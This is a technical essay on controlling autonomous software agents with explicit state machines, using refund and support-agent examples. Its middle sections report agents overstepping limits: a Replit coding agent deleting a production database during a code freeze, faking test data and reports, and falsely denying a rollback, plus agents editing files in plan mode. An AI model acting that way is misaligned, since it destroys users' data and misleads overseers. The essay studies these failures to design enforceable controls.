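# Explicit state machines for controlling autonomous software agents

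## What a state machine is, and what it means to declare a state change

A finite state machine describes a system that is always in exactly one of a limited number of named situations, called states, and changes state only in response to events. Engineers use them to design lifts, traffic lights, network protocols and aircraft controls. The standard small example is a turnstile. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two events can occur in either state. Someone can insert a coin or push the arm. Four rules cover everything the turnstile can do. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile, and a push through an unlocked one locks it again. A push against a locked arm changes nothing, nor does a coin inserted when the turnstile is already unlocked.

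The same method can govern an autonomous software agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. Today a language model usually makes the choices, but the model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the controller, reads that text, runs the tools the model asks for, records the results and determines what may happen next. A common controller is a bare loop that calls the model, runs its requests and repeats until the requests stop. Such a program does not record which stage the task has reached, so a reader has to infer it from the conversation so far. A controller built as a state machine always stores the name of the current state, and its programmer has written down beforehand every change of state it may make. People can then work out which orders of steps are possible before the agent runs. The open question about such controllers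 is how useful this is when a language model makes choices that nobody can list in advance.

### States, events, guards and data

Mathematically, a deterministic finite state machine has five parts: a finite set *S* of states, a finite set *E* of events, an initial state *s*₀, a set *F* of final states in which the machine has finished, and a transition function δ. The function takes the current state and an event and returns the next state, δ(*s*, *e*) = *s*′. An event can be a tool result, a human approval, a customer message or a timer expiring. Each triple (*s*, *e*, *s*′) that the designer writes into δ is a declared transition. The function is usually partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs of state and event, so the designer must also decide what the machine does when such a pair occurs.

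Most practical machines attach conditions to their transitions. *Statecharts* (Harel, 1987), whose notation later became part of the Unified Modeling Language, gave the general form: when an event occurs in state A, and condition C holds at that moment, the system goes to state B. The condition, called a guard, tests data that the machine stores alongside the named state, such as a retry counter, an amount of money or the text of the conversation. These data make up the extended state. With data *d*, a transition becomes a rule with five entries, (*s*, *e*, *g*, *u*, *s*′), where the guard *g*(*d*) must be true for the machine to take the transition and *u*(*d*) gives the new data.

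Extended state reduces the number of named states a machine needs. To allow three attempts at an identity check, a designer could draw three copies of the checking state, or draw one copy and add a counter and a guard. With the counter, changing the limit from three attempts to ten means changing one number. However, the name of the state no longer determines what the machine will do next, because that also depends on the counter. The named states can still be listed, but the combinations of state and data can't in practice, because a single 32-bit integer can take over four billion values and a conversation has no practical limit on its length.

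### A refund agent

For example, an agent might handle refund requests for an online shop. It asks the customer for the order number and the reason for the request, uses an identity service to check who the customer is, waits for a staff member to approve the refund, and sends the money. This work has six states: COLLECTING, VERIFYING, AWAITING_APPROVAL, PAYING, CLOSED and FAILED. COLLECTING is the initial state, and CLOSED and FAILED are final. Seven events can occur, and the whole transition function fits in seven rows.

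| Current state | Event | Next state | Source of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLLECTING | details_given | VERIFYING | the model, after talking with the customer |
| VERIFYING | identity_ok | AWAITING_APPROVAL | the identity service |
| VERIFYING | identity_bad | FAILED | the identity service |
| AWAITING_APPROVAL | approved | PAYING | a member of staff |
| AWAITING_APPROVAL | refused | CLOSED | a member of staff |
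| PAYING | payment_ok | CLOSED | the payment provider |
| PAYING | payment_error | FAILED | the payment provider |

Six states and seven events make 42 pairs. The table declares seven of them, and the controller refuses the other 35.

In the third column, PAYING appears only once, in a row that starts from AWAITING_APPROVAL, which also appears only once, in a row that starts from VERIFYING. Every route to a payment therefore passes through an identity check and then an approval, regardless of what the customer writes or how the model interprets it. The machine has only four complete histories, none longer than four steps: a failed identity check, a refusal by staff, a successful payment and a failed payment. A person can check a table this small by reading it, and model checking automates the same search for larger tables.

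All of this holds for the running program only if the program obeys the table. Three requirements secure that:

1. One variable holds the state.
2. One function may write that variable.
3. The function refuses and logs any pair of state and event that is not in the table.

Each time the function receives an event, it reads the current state and looks up that pair of state and event. If it finds a row and the row's guard holds, it writes the next state and records the change. Otherwise it leaves the state unchanged and records the refusal, with the time, the state and the event.

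The single writer matters because the table doesn't constrain the program unless code enforces it. If a helper routine elsewhere can assign PAYING to the variable directly, the reasoning about the third column no longer holds, and nothing in the table shows it. *Automatic Analysis of Consistency Between Implementations and Requirements* notes that safety properties proved of a system's requirements may fail in the code that implements them, and describes a tool that checks whether the transitions in the code are exactly those in the requirements. The tool relies on programmers to annotate their code with comments about the relevant variables. There is far less to compare when a function reads its transitions from the table while it runs, because a reviewer then has to inspect that function and make sure that nothing else writes the variable.

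W3C (2015), the web standards body, put a similar restriction in SCXML, its language for writing state machines in XML. Implementers may add their own instructions with almost any effect, but those instructions must not change the state except by raising an event that triggers a transition.

The SCXML standard is less strict about undeclared events than the rule above. An interpreter that finds no matching transition discards the event and need not report it. For an agent, this loses useful evidence. An `approved` event that arrives in COLLECTING may mean that the model has tried to skip a step or that a member of staff has clicked on an outdated page. A second `payment_ok` in CLOSED may mean that the customer has received the money twice. The state doesn't change in either case, so the event can be discovered only if it is logged. In SCXML, a designer can get the stricter behaviour by wrapping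 the whole machine in an outer state with one catch-all transition that has no target and writes a log entry. This works because the interpreter tries an outer state's transitions only after the inner ones have failed to match.

### One variable against four flags

A programmer who starts without a state machine is likely to track the same refund with four yes/no flags: `verified`, `approved`, `paid` and `closed`. The flags have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but only five correspond to states of the refund machine. The other eleven describe situations that should never arise, including four in which `paid` is true and `approved` is false. Nothing in the program's data prevents these combinations, so every piece of code that sets a flag has to check the others first, and a single forgotten check can produce an invalid combination. A crash between two assignments can also leave a case paid but not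 closed, whereas a single variable changes from PAYING to CLOSED in one write.

Flags can also give two different situations the same description. A refund in PAYING and a refund in FAILED after a payment error are both verified, approved, not paid and not closed. A program that checks only the flags cannot distinguish a payment still to be made from one that went wrong, and may send the money again. The programmer can add a fifth flag, `failed`, to separate the two, but this raises the number of combinations to 32.

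Named states lose information too. CLOSED covers both refunds that the shop paid and refunds that it turned down, and a report on the month's spending has to separate the two. The designer can split CLOSED into two states or record the amount paid in the extended state. Recording the amount is usually sensible, but it can reintroduce the flags. If guards all over the machine begin to test a `paid` field, the data again controls what the machine does, and the table no longer shows that control. If a value changes which steps may come next, it probably belongs in the name of the state.

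### At most one answer, and always an answer

A machine is deterministic if each pair of state and event has at most one next state, and complete if each pair has a defined response. The refund table is deterministic because no pair occurs in two rows. The refusal rule makes it complete because refusal is a defined response. Formally, the rule makes the partial function δ total by mapping each undeclared pair to the old state and the verdict "refused".

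Guards make both properties harder to see. Suppose the shop wants to give customers three tries at the identity check. The row for `identity_bad` then splits in two, based on a count of failed checks that includes the latest one. If the count is below three, the machine returns to COLLECTING; if it is three or more, the machine goes to FAILED. If the first guard were "at most three", both rows would apply at the third failure and the machine would no longer be deterministic. If the second were "more than three", neither row would apply at the third failure, and the controller would reject a genuine result from the identity service and stay in VERIFYING. So the guards for a pair must never be true together, and one of them must always be true (their disjunction must be a tautology). *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* describes this kind of analysis on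 a large real specification, where the Boolean expressions are too big to check by eye.

People miss such errors even when they look for them. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a checking tool from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The tool took a set of tables as input, some of which give a system's next mode as a function of its current mode and an event, much as the refund table does. In two experiments on the requirements of a medium-sized Navy avionics application, it found missing cases and nondeterminism, although two independent teams had already reviewed the specification systematically. The checks are simple, but there are so many that reviewers tire. The article quotes an observation from the certification of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada that such checks distracted reviewers from the harder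 safety questions.

*Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) sets a stricter standard of completeness for software that controls physical processes. A robust machine needs a behaviour for every possible input in every state, conditions on the transitions out of each state that together cover all cases, and a behaviour for when no input arrives within a given time. The refund table fails the last requirement. If the payment provider never answers, the table's rules allow the refund to stay in PAYING forever. Adding an eighth event, `timeout`, raises the number of state-event pairs to 48 and forces the designer to decide what should happen when the provider doesn't answer. The refund should probably not move to FAILED without a further check, because the money may already have been sent.

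Even then, as Leveson points out, such criteria ensure only that the machine always has a transition to take, not that the designers thought of everything the environment can do. A table can even make omissions harder to notice. Leveson cites experiments by Fischhoff in which people diagnosed problems using fault-tree diagrams that left out important causes. Novices and experts alike overlooked the missing causes, though the experts could be expected to know of them. The refund table could mislead people in the same way, because it looks complete and refuses forgotten events just as it refuses deliberately forbidden ones. This is another reason to log refusals and have somebody read the log. A pair that appears there every day is more likely to have been left out of the table by mistake than to be part of an attack.

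### Large machines: nested and parallel states

The case for writing down every transition came from an aircraft project. In 1982 Israel Aircraft Industries hired David Harel as a consultant to the engineers designing the avionics of the Lavi, a fighter. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel recalls asking them what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button on the stick. They opened one of two volumes of specification, each some 900 to 1,000 pages long, and read out a clause. He asked whether that still held with a missile locked on a ground target, and they found a clause in the other volume that contradicted it. After five or six such questions the engineers were often unsure and called the customer, the air force. By the eighth or ninth, the customer often had no answer either. Whichever programmer wrote that piece of code would then decide. Long written instructions to a language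 model can have the same problem, since they too spread the rules for one action over many paragraphs.

The engineers already talked in terms of modes and the events that changed them, so a state machine was a natural way to record what they described. A flat one would have been useless because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, and a diagram with an arrow for every transition becomes too tangled to read. Harel addressed this with the statechart, which adds nesting and parallelism to the ordinary diagram and lets one part broadcast events to the others.

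Nesting means that a state can contain other states. A machine in the outer state is in exactly one of the inner states, and an arrow that leaves the outer state applies to all of them. Suppose the shop lets customers withdraw a request at any time before payment. The flat table needs three more rows, one each for COLLECTING, VERIFYING and AWAITING_APPROVAL. In a statechart, the designer draws a box around the three states, calls it OPEN, and draws one arrow from its edge to CLOSED. The arrow also applies to any state later added inside the box.

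Nesting makes determinism harder to ensure, because the arrows that can fire from a state now include those of every box around it. If VERIFYING had its own arrow for a withdrawal, a withdrawal could trigger either that arrow or the one from OPEN. Harel treated such a conflict as a contradiction that designers should avoid. W3C gave priority to the innermost state and, among several matching transitions in the same state, to the first in the document. Both approaches can give a deterministic machine, but a designer who does not know which convention the software follows can misread the diagram.

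Parallel states represent components that change independently, such as the gearbox and brakes in Harel's example of a car. A flat diagram needs a separate state for every combination, so a component with two states and another with three require six, and two components with a thousand states each require a million. A statechart draws the components side by side as separate regions, so the designer specifies only two thousand states and the million combinations remain implicit. Harel's running example, his own digital watch, had six such regions, for its main display, each of its two alarms, its chime, its battery and its light.

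A machine with parallel regions is in a combination of states rather than exactly one. Each region is in exactly one of its own states, unless those states contain regions themselves. W3C calls the set of all currently active states the machine's state configuration, and a transition leads from one configuration to another. The rule about one variable still holds if that variable stores the whole configuration and a single function writes it. In SCXML the regions are active together, but they process each event one after another in a fixed order, so differences in timing between regions cannot change the result.

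The four flags can also be seen as a statechart with four parallel regions of two states each. The flaw is that approval and payment have separate regions even though they are not independent. A separate region does suit the refund agent's connection to the customer, online or offline, because a refund can be at any stage while the customer is away.

### What the model is still free to do

A statechart specifies when things happen and leaves how they happen to some other description. Harel distinguished actions, which take negligible time, from activities, which take longer, such as a beep, a display or a long computation. The machine starts an activity when it enters a state and stops it when it leaves. A language model's work fits the category of activities well. In the COLLECTING state, the model may ask its questions in any order and any wording, apologise, change language or look up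 an old order without changing the state. SCXML implements this boundary by letting a state start an outside service, which the interpreter must cancel when the machine leaves that state.

The model can affect the state only by proposing an event. When it reports `details_given`, the controller looks up the current state and event, and moves the refund to VERIFYING. If the model reports `approved` while the refund is still in COLLECTING, the controller finds no matching row, refuses the event and logs it. This happens whether the model misread the customer's "my manager approved this" as an approval or somebody planted the word in an email. Only the controller is deterministic. The same state, event and data always give the same next state, but the same conversation may lead the model to propose different events at different times.

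The table restricts the order of events, but it does not establish who raised an event or whether it is true. In AWAITING_APPROVAL the table allows `approved`, so a controller that accepts the event from anyone will accept it from the model. The last column of the refund table is there to address this. The controller should accept `approved` only from the approval system that staff use, and the two payment events only from the provider, which a guard on the sender can enforce. The controller must also hold the only credentials for the payment tool, because a model that can call the tool directly does not need a transition to PAYING. Even then, the model can report `details_given` with the wrong order number. If the identity check passes and a hurried member of staff approves, the machine will pay the wrong refund through a valid sequence of declared transitions.

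## A code freeze that existed only in the conversation: the Replit database deletion

Replit is an online service for building and hosting software. Users describe what they want, and a coding agent writes, runs and publishes the program. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent more than a week building an application this way. He ordered a code freeze, a period when nobody may change a program. During the freeze the agent deleted the application's production database, which held its live records.

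### What happened, and who reported it

Lemkin posted about the project on X as he worked, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes many of his posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, but a day later he complained that it had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The Stack reproduces another post from 18 July, in which he said Replit had deleted the entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". On 19 July he wrote that a rollback had worked, although the agent had told him it was impossible. He resumed work and tried to freeze the code again. On 20 July he wrote that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit. He added that the agent had broken the new freeze seconds after he posted this.

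Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion the same day. In a post that NDTV reprinted, he wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. He announced that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a mode for planning and chat only. He said users could already restore a project from a backup with one click. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

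SaaStr published its own account after Replit announced these changes. The company reports losing 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and confirms that it recovered the data. It also explains that an agent working on a draft could reach live records because development and production shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not expected.

The agent's own statements are much weaker evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and it said yes. It gave the same record counts that SaaStr later published, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin asked for a score, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. A language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it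 describes what led to the command, so a log of the agent's commands would be better evidence. The same agent was wrong about the rollback. SaaStr attributes that error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, although The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes.

The accounts also disagree about the warning that Lemkin said he had given the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr links it to the freeze, The Register to a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people, and another press report in the AI Incident Database to unwanted code changes. This doesn't affect the main sequence of events. Lemkin and Masad agree that the agent deleted production data, and Masad did not dispute the freeze. He wrote that Replit had heard the "code freeze" complaint "loud and clear".

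### Two states that would have refused the write

Lemkin's warnings all went into the text the model uses to choose its next action. Nothing in the accounts suggests that any other part of Replit's software acted on them, and SaaStr concluded that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. In the refund machine's terms, the freeze was a few lines of extended state that no guard tested, so the controller had no check to block the model's destructive database command.

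A code freeze stated only in the conversation may work for hours before it fails. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring the freeze at each action, independently each time, its chance of completing *n* actions without a violation would be 0.999ⁿ, or about 37% for a thousand actions. The rate is invented, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, but even a small rate matters over many actions, and SaaStr counted more than 100 hours of work before the deletion.

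A controller needs only two states, OPEN and FROZEN, to refuse the write. It classifies every tool call the model requests as a `read` or `write` event. Two further events, `freeze` and `lift`, change the state.

| Current state | Event | Next state | Source of the event | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | read | OPEN | the model | runs the call |
| OPEN | write | OPEN | the model | runs the call |
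| OPEN | freeze | FROZEN | the user or the model | shows that the project is frozen |
| FROZEN | read | FROZEN | the model | runs the call |
| FROZEN | lift | OPEN | the user only | shows that the project is open |

Two states and four events make eight pairs, and the table lists five. Two of the other three are harmless: freezing a project that is already frozen, and lifting a freeze that doesn't exist. The third is a write in the FROZEN state. The controller refuses the write, logs it and returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, so the model can describe the change it attempted and continue reading. For this to work, the controller must look up the pair before it runs the tool, and only one component may change the state variable, as in the refund agent.

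The model may raise `freeze` because a mistaken freeze wastes only a little time. It may not raise `lift`, because if it could end its own freeze, the freeze would again depend on the model following an instruction. The user should lift the freeze with a button or command that the model cannot operate.

The main difficulty is deciding which calls are writes. A tool that edits files clearly writes, but a shell command can list a directory or erase it, and a test suite may reset a database before it runs. The Register reports that Lemkin found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. A cautious controller therefore treats every call as a write unless it is on a list of operations known to be read-only.

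### What the machine would not have fixed

Lemkin ordered the freeze by typing it in the chat. With this controller, the same message would have left the state OPEN unless the model turned it into a `freeze` event, and the model could have failed to do that, just as it failed to obey the order. A visible label showing the current state would at least have shown him that the project was still open.

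The controller also has to store the state in a variable that is shared by all sessions that can change the project. A freeze applies to a project, but coding agents usually attach their modes to a conversation. In the desktop app for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, choosing plan mode affects only the current session, according to the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. A second session, or a colleague's, could then write to a project that the first user believes is frozen.

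Excessive database access is a separate problem. The agent could reach production data during development, so a script it had written earlier could delete records over that connection without a new request to the controller. The state machine also permits deletion in OPEN, so an agent could have done the same damage an hour before the freeze began. Separate development and production databases protect the live records in both states. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database and, for most applications, gives the agent access to a read-only copy of production data. When Replit introduced the separation, developers had to move changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The separation would probably have saved Lemkin's records without any freeze, but it would not have stopped the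 agent from changing his code.

A state machine also doesn't check what the agent tells its user. The agent could still have invented test results in FROZEN, or claimed that no rollback existed. Lemkin could have used the log of accepted and refused calls to check some of these claims, for example by seeing whether a test had run at all.

### Planning modes held in the prompt

Many coding agents now have a planning mode, in which the agent may read a project and propose changes but should not make them. Replit (2025) added one in September, two months after the incident. In its current documentation, *Plan mode*, Replit promises that users can ask questions and get advice without modifying the project's code or data. SaaStr had welcomed the idea because it would have let the team keep talking to the agent during the freeze, but doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze.

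Whether a planning mode can enforce anything depends on how the developers built it, and the simplest way to build one is to give the model instructions. The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's version in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025). Entering the mode added a short text to the conversation telling the model to edit nothing except a plan file, and the software repeated reminders of this. The tools for writing files remained available, although he had expected the tools to become read-only, and the agent apparently used one of them to edit its plan. Entering and leaving the mode were also tools, so the agent could switch to planning on its own, while leaving led to a screen where the user approved the plan. Ronacher called this "a little state machine", but he found no enforcement apart from the prompts, so the named state did not determine which writes the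 software would run.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported models disregarding the mode. In *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, a user let the agent make a test change, saw the program crash and switched back to planning. The agent then edited a source file and compiled the program, although the conversation contained a reminder almost identical to the one Ronacher found. A Cursor employee replied that the reminder is usually enough, but that a model can get the mode wrong, especially in a long conversation. The report attributes the error to "debugging momentum", a phrase from the model's own account that deserves as little trust as the Replit agent's "panic".

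Other reports fit the same pattern. In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, the agent tried to delete lines from a deployed file through the shell, and failed only because the deletion required an administrator's password. After a user reported repeated edits in *Plan mode allows editing files still*, Cursor staff suggested switching from Gemini 3 Pro to a model with which the mode worked "more stably". Carlos_Pineiro reported another case, with a version from March 2026, in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*. Staff advised starting a new chat because the restriction held better early in a session. Since the restriction's reliability varies with the model and the length of the chat, it probably depends on the model continuing to follow an instruction. These individual complaints cannot show how often such edits happen.

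Staff later told Carlos_Pineiro that an update had fixed the problem. Arya_Bhatt described persuading the agent to write files while planning in *Better access management when agent in different mode*, and asked Cursor to remove write permission in the software instead of relying on instructions. Staff answered that plan mode should now edit only Markdown files, the format of its plans. This moves the decision about which files the agent can edit into the controller, although the agent can still change other Markdown documentation.

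An instruction may be enough during planning, when the only risk is an unwanted edit that the user can undo. Ronacher prefers to ask the agent for a plan in a file that he can read and edit, with no special mode. A freeze on a live database needs more than an instruction, because an agent that misses it once can destroy data.

### Planning modes held in the controller

A controller can enforce the mode by leaving the write tools off the list it sends to the model, or by listing them and blocking the calls. Leaving them off keeps the model from wasting steps on calls that cannot succeed, while blocking leaves a record of each attempt, which helps a developer discover that the model has misinterpreted the mode. A controller that leaves a tool off the list should still refuse calls to it, since a model can try to call a tool that is not listed. Both methods restrict kinds of action, whereas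 Soteria, covered in a later section, checks individual calls against a verified plan.

Plan mode blocks different actions in each product. Continue, an open-source coding assistant, withholds the tools for editing files and running terminal commands. However, Continue's *What is Plan mode?* lists all MCP tools as still available. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside services, so a connected tool that writes to a database would remain usable while the agent plans. xAI's *Plan mode* says that its agent instead blocks calls, rejecting every edit except those to the plan file, even when the user has chosen to approve all actions automatically. However, a shell command can still write to a file, and the mode does not restrict edits by subagents, the helper agents to which the main agent delegates work.

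Snowflake, a database company, offers the design closest to what Lemkin needed. According to its *Agent mode and Plan mode*, Snowflake's planning mode permits only read-only shell commands and database statements that retrieve or describe data. Under the same restriction, Lemkin's agent could have inspected the tables but not deleted them.

Anthropic's current documentation describes firmer enforcement in Claude Code than Ronacher found in December 2025. Edits stay blocked until the user approves a plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. In those sessions, Claude Code still instructs the model not to edit, but if the model attempts an edit, Claude Code runs it without asking the user. Ronacher wrote that he normally gives the agent all permissions, so he may have been describing this exception, or Anthropic may have changed the product since.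 The exception matters in practice because 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's developer toolkit is stricter. It sends file edits during planning to the developer's own approval function even if the developer has enabled the bypass option, and subagents inherit the planning mode.

Claude Code also has an auto mode, which falls between a prompt and a fixed rule. In this mode, a second model reviews many actions before they run and can block them. If the user has typed "don't push", the reviewer should block a push even if the first model decides it is time to push. It could therefore have blocked actions that violated a typed freeze like Lemkin's. But Anthropic warns that such boundaries "are not stored as rules". The reviewer finds them by rereading the conversation, so a boundary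 can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation and removes the message that contained it. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the user writes into the settings and which blocks matching calls in every mode.

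## The same agent written as a loop, as ordinary code and as a state machine

A controller can keep track of an agent's situation in the local variables of a running loop, in an ordinary program's current position, or in a named state. All three can run the same agent. They differ most when the agent has to stop and later resume from the same point, because a server crashes or a person has to approve something.

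Formally, even the bare loop is a state machine. panqiwei's *An atypical state machine* describes it as one that classical methods cannot verify, with a nearly infinite state space and a non-deterministic transition function. Still, panqiwei considers the loop more natural for open-ended exploration, and an explicit graph more transparent when people can define the workflow beforehand.

### A loop that has to wait for approval

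Stately's tutorial *Migrating from a hand-rolled loop* rewrites a small customer-support agent as a state machine. Stately makes XState, a state-machine library. It wrote the example to teach a newer agent library that is still in alpha, so the tutorial does not describe a real migration.

The original agent is a `while` loop. In each round, the program calls the model, which can search for information freely but can send an email only if a person approves it. The loop ends when the model makes no more tool calls or after eight rounds.

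When the model outputs a request to send an email, the loop calls a function named `approve`. If that call doesn't return approval, the loop returns a result marked `pending` and ends. The conversation and the round counter are lost because they exist only in the loop's local variables. If the person approves an hour later, the program has nothing to resume and would have to start again, and the model might write a different email. The loop also returns `pending` when the person refuses, so the label doesn't distinguish a refusal from an answer that has not come yet.

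The programmer could instead let the loop wait inside `approve` until somebody answers. This keeps the variables only while the process stays alive. Stately's *Thinking in state machines* includes a loop that may wait days for a human reply, and a restart during that time would erase everything the loop had stored.

The email example has a more serious fault, which is that the loop sends the email before it calls `approve`. This happens because the loop uses a software kit that runs a tool during the same call in which the model generates the request for it. The fault is easy to miss because, in the loop's own code, the approval check comes before the line that marks the email as sent.

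Some of these faults don't come from using a loop. A programmer can stop the email from going out before approval by giving the model a tool that only drafts it, and sending it from separate code after the approval. Stately also objects that the loop can't be tested without a live model, which is true because this loop creates its own connection to the model. A second loop in the same tutorial receives its model calls as parameters, and its tests replace them with fakes. The lost state is harder to fix, because the programmer has to save the variables and write code that returns to the right line.

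### Ordinary code that survives a restart

Durable execution systems, such as Temporal and Restate, do this automatically. The programmer writes an ordinary function and passes every model call, tool call and wait through the system, which saves each result in a log. The support agent could then look like this:

```
repeat up to 8 times:
    answer = step(ask model, with search)
    choice = step(ask model what to do next, answer)
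    if choice is "reply": return answer
    if choice is "send email":
        if wait_for(approval of choice.draft) is "no": return "declined"
        step(send choice.draft)
return "step limit"
```

Here `step` does a piece of work and logs its result, and `wait_for` suspends the function until a person answers. If the server restarts two days into the wait, the system runs the function again from its first line, but for each `step` already in the log it returns the saved result instead of repeating the work. The function soon returns to the wait with the same variables as before. The position in the code serves as the state, and replaying the log restores it.

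The replay has to use the saved model output. If the system called the model again, it could get a different draft, and the person's approval would then apply to an email that nobody had read. The code between the steps must also be deterministic. If it reads the clock or draws a random number directly, it may take a different branch during the replay and no longer match the log. Such values have to go through a `step` too.

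This design has many advantages. The order of the lines ensures that every email follows its own approval, and any programmer can see this without learning a new notation. Loops, exceptions and local variables work as usual, and nobody has to maintain a separate table. A function can call another function that has waits of its own, while a state machine would need nested states or a second machine to do this. The system can also handle errors. Restate retries a failing call a limited number of times with growing delays, then pauses the run so that people can fix the cause and resume it. A programmer whose only complaint about a loop is that it can't wait or survive a crash should probably choose durable execution rather than rewrite the loop as a state machine.

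If the server crashes after sending the email but before saving the result, replaying the log may send it again. State machines have the same weakness. The usual remedy for both is to attach a unique identifier to each email or payment so that the receiving service can ignore a duplicate. Another problem arises if a programmer adds a step before the wait while a case is waiting there, because the old log no longer matches the new code.

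Durable code works less well when many events can arrive at any time. The function above handles an approval on only one line. If the customer withdraws the request during a search, or a second approval arrives after the email has been sent, the code has no response, and nothing prompts the programmer to write one. In a table, each of these situations is a pair of state and event that a reviewer can look up. The position in the code also has no name, so staff cannot list all cases awaiting approval unless the programmer records a separate status, which may not match the code's actual position.

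### The support agent with named states

Stately's version of the support agent has eight states. In `checkingSteps`, the controller compares the round counter with the limit. In `assisting`, the model works on the request and can search any number of times. In `deciding`, it must choose one of three events: `REPLY`, `CONTINUE` or `SEND_EMAIL`. `SEND_EMAIL` carries a draft to `awaitingApproval`, where the machine waits for a person to answer. Only `APPROVE` leads from there to `sending`, after which the machine returns to `checkingSteps`. The final states are `replied`, `declined` and `failed`.

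The model can still call search as a tool, but it can only propose an email, and only the controller can send it. While waiting for the person's answer, the program can save the machine as JSON, and another process can load it days later and continue with the answer. The library can also run under a durable execution system, which then keeps the timers.

With named states, Stately could write a test that follows every choice the model and the person can make, without calling a model. The test checks whether the machine is ever in `sending` while the variable `approved` is false. Stately counts 766 paths, and arithmetic gives the same number. Each round has four possible outcomes. A reply or a rejected email ends the run, while `CONTINUE` or an approved email starts another round. So 2ᵏ⁻¹ paths reach round *k*, and 2ᵏ paths end in it. Over eight rounds, 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510 paths end this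 way, and another 2⁸ = 256 reach the step limit.

The test finds no unapproved email on any of these paths. However, `APPROVE` is the only transition that writes `approved`, so the variable stays true after the first approval. The present machine has no other route into `sending`, but if a later change added one, the test could miss a second email sent without its own approval. A stronger test would compare the draft being sent with the draft last approved.

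Another agent in the tutorial writes patches for programs. Its machine checks each patch against the release rule twice, using independently written code for each check. If the second check fails, the machine enters a final state called `illegallyShipped`, which exists only so that a test can show that the machine never reaches it. The model may choose to retry or ask a person, but it has no event for releasing a patch. The machine also handles failures that would end the loop. If the reviewing model is unavailable in the second round, the loop stops with an error and loses the patch, while the machine keeps the patch and waits for a person.

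To convert a loop into a state machine, a programmer first has to find its states. Stately's example is an agent that sorts support tickets. A variable that stays empty until the agent has written a draft marks the boundary between two states. The `escalated` flag also represents a state. The reviewer's possible verdicts (send, revise or escalate) become events, and the check of the revision count against a limit becomes a guard.

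Converting the loop into a state machine can change what the agent does. In the ticket loop, a third request for a revision makes the program send the draft without further changes. In the machine, the guard blocks that request, and the reviewing model has to choose between sending and escalating. Stately therefore advises moving the existing model calls into the machine unchanged and altering the approval step afterwards. If a programmer does both at once, either change could be the cause of a difference in behaviour.

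### Loom, a coding agent with seven states

The states of the support agent describe its task, but a state machine can also describe the agent loop itself, whatever the task. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley built a coding agent called Loom this way in Rust. In *Loom*, Huntley (2025) calls the software an unstable research project and warns others not to use it, so it is useful here as a design. In *everything is a ralph loop*, Huntley argues for running agents in loops that give them one task per pass. The two ideas are compatible, since a state machine can control each run that the loop starts.

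Loom's documentation lists these states:

| State | Situation |
|---|---|
| WaitingForUserInput | the agent is idle |
| CallingLlm | a request to the language model is in progress |
| ProcessingLlmResponse | the controller checks whether the response contains tool calls |
| ExecutingTools | one or more tools are running |
| PostToolsHook | follow-up work is running, such as saving changed files to version control |
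| Error | a call has failed and may be tried again |
| ShuttingDown | the agent has finished |

Each state holds only the data it needs. For example, CallingLlm holds the conversation and the number of retries so far, while WaitingForUserInput holds only the conversation. An agent waiting for user input therefore can't have a leftover retry count that contradicts its state, as it could if the code used separate flags.

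One function, `handle_event`, contains all the transitions. It takes an event, checks the current state, updates it and returns an action, such as "send this request to the model" or "run these tools". The calling program carries out the action, handles all input and output, and reports each result as a new event. In automata theory, this is a Mealy machine with the function *f*(*s*, *e*) = (*s*′, *a*), where *s* is the current state, *e* the event, *s*′ the new state and *a* the action.

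Suppose a user asks Loom to correct a typing error in a file. The events, states and actions are then as follows:

| Event | New state | Action for the caller |
|---|---|---|
| the user's message arrives | CallingLlm | send the request to the model |
| the model's response is complete and asks for a file edit | ProcessingLlmResponse, then ExecutingTools | run the editing tool |
| the tool finishes | PostToolsHook | run the follow-up work |
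| the follow-up work finishes | CallingLlm | send the tool's result to the model |
| the model's response is complete and contains only text | ProcessingLlmResponse, then WaitingForUserInput | wait for the user |

The machine leaves ProcessingLlmResponse without waiting for another event. If the response had contained several tool calls, the machine would have stayed in ExecutingTools until the last one finished. If none of the tools could change files, it would have skipped PostToolsHook and gone back to CallingLlm.

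The table prevents the controller from calling the model while tools are still running, or from skipping the follow-up work after an edit. But it has no approval step between a tool call and its execution. If the model called a tool to delete the file instead of correcting it, Loom would go through the same valid transitions. The refund machine could prevent a payment before approval because its states represented stages of the refund, whereas Loom's states represent stages of an agent loop and so restrict only the order of operations within that loop.

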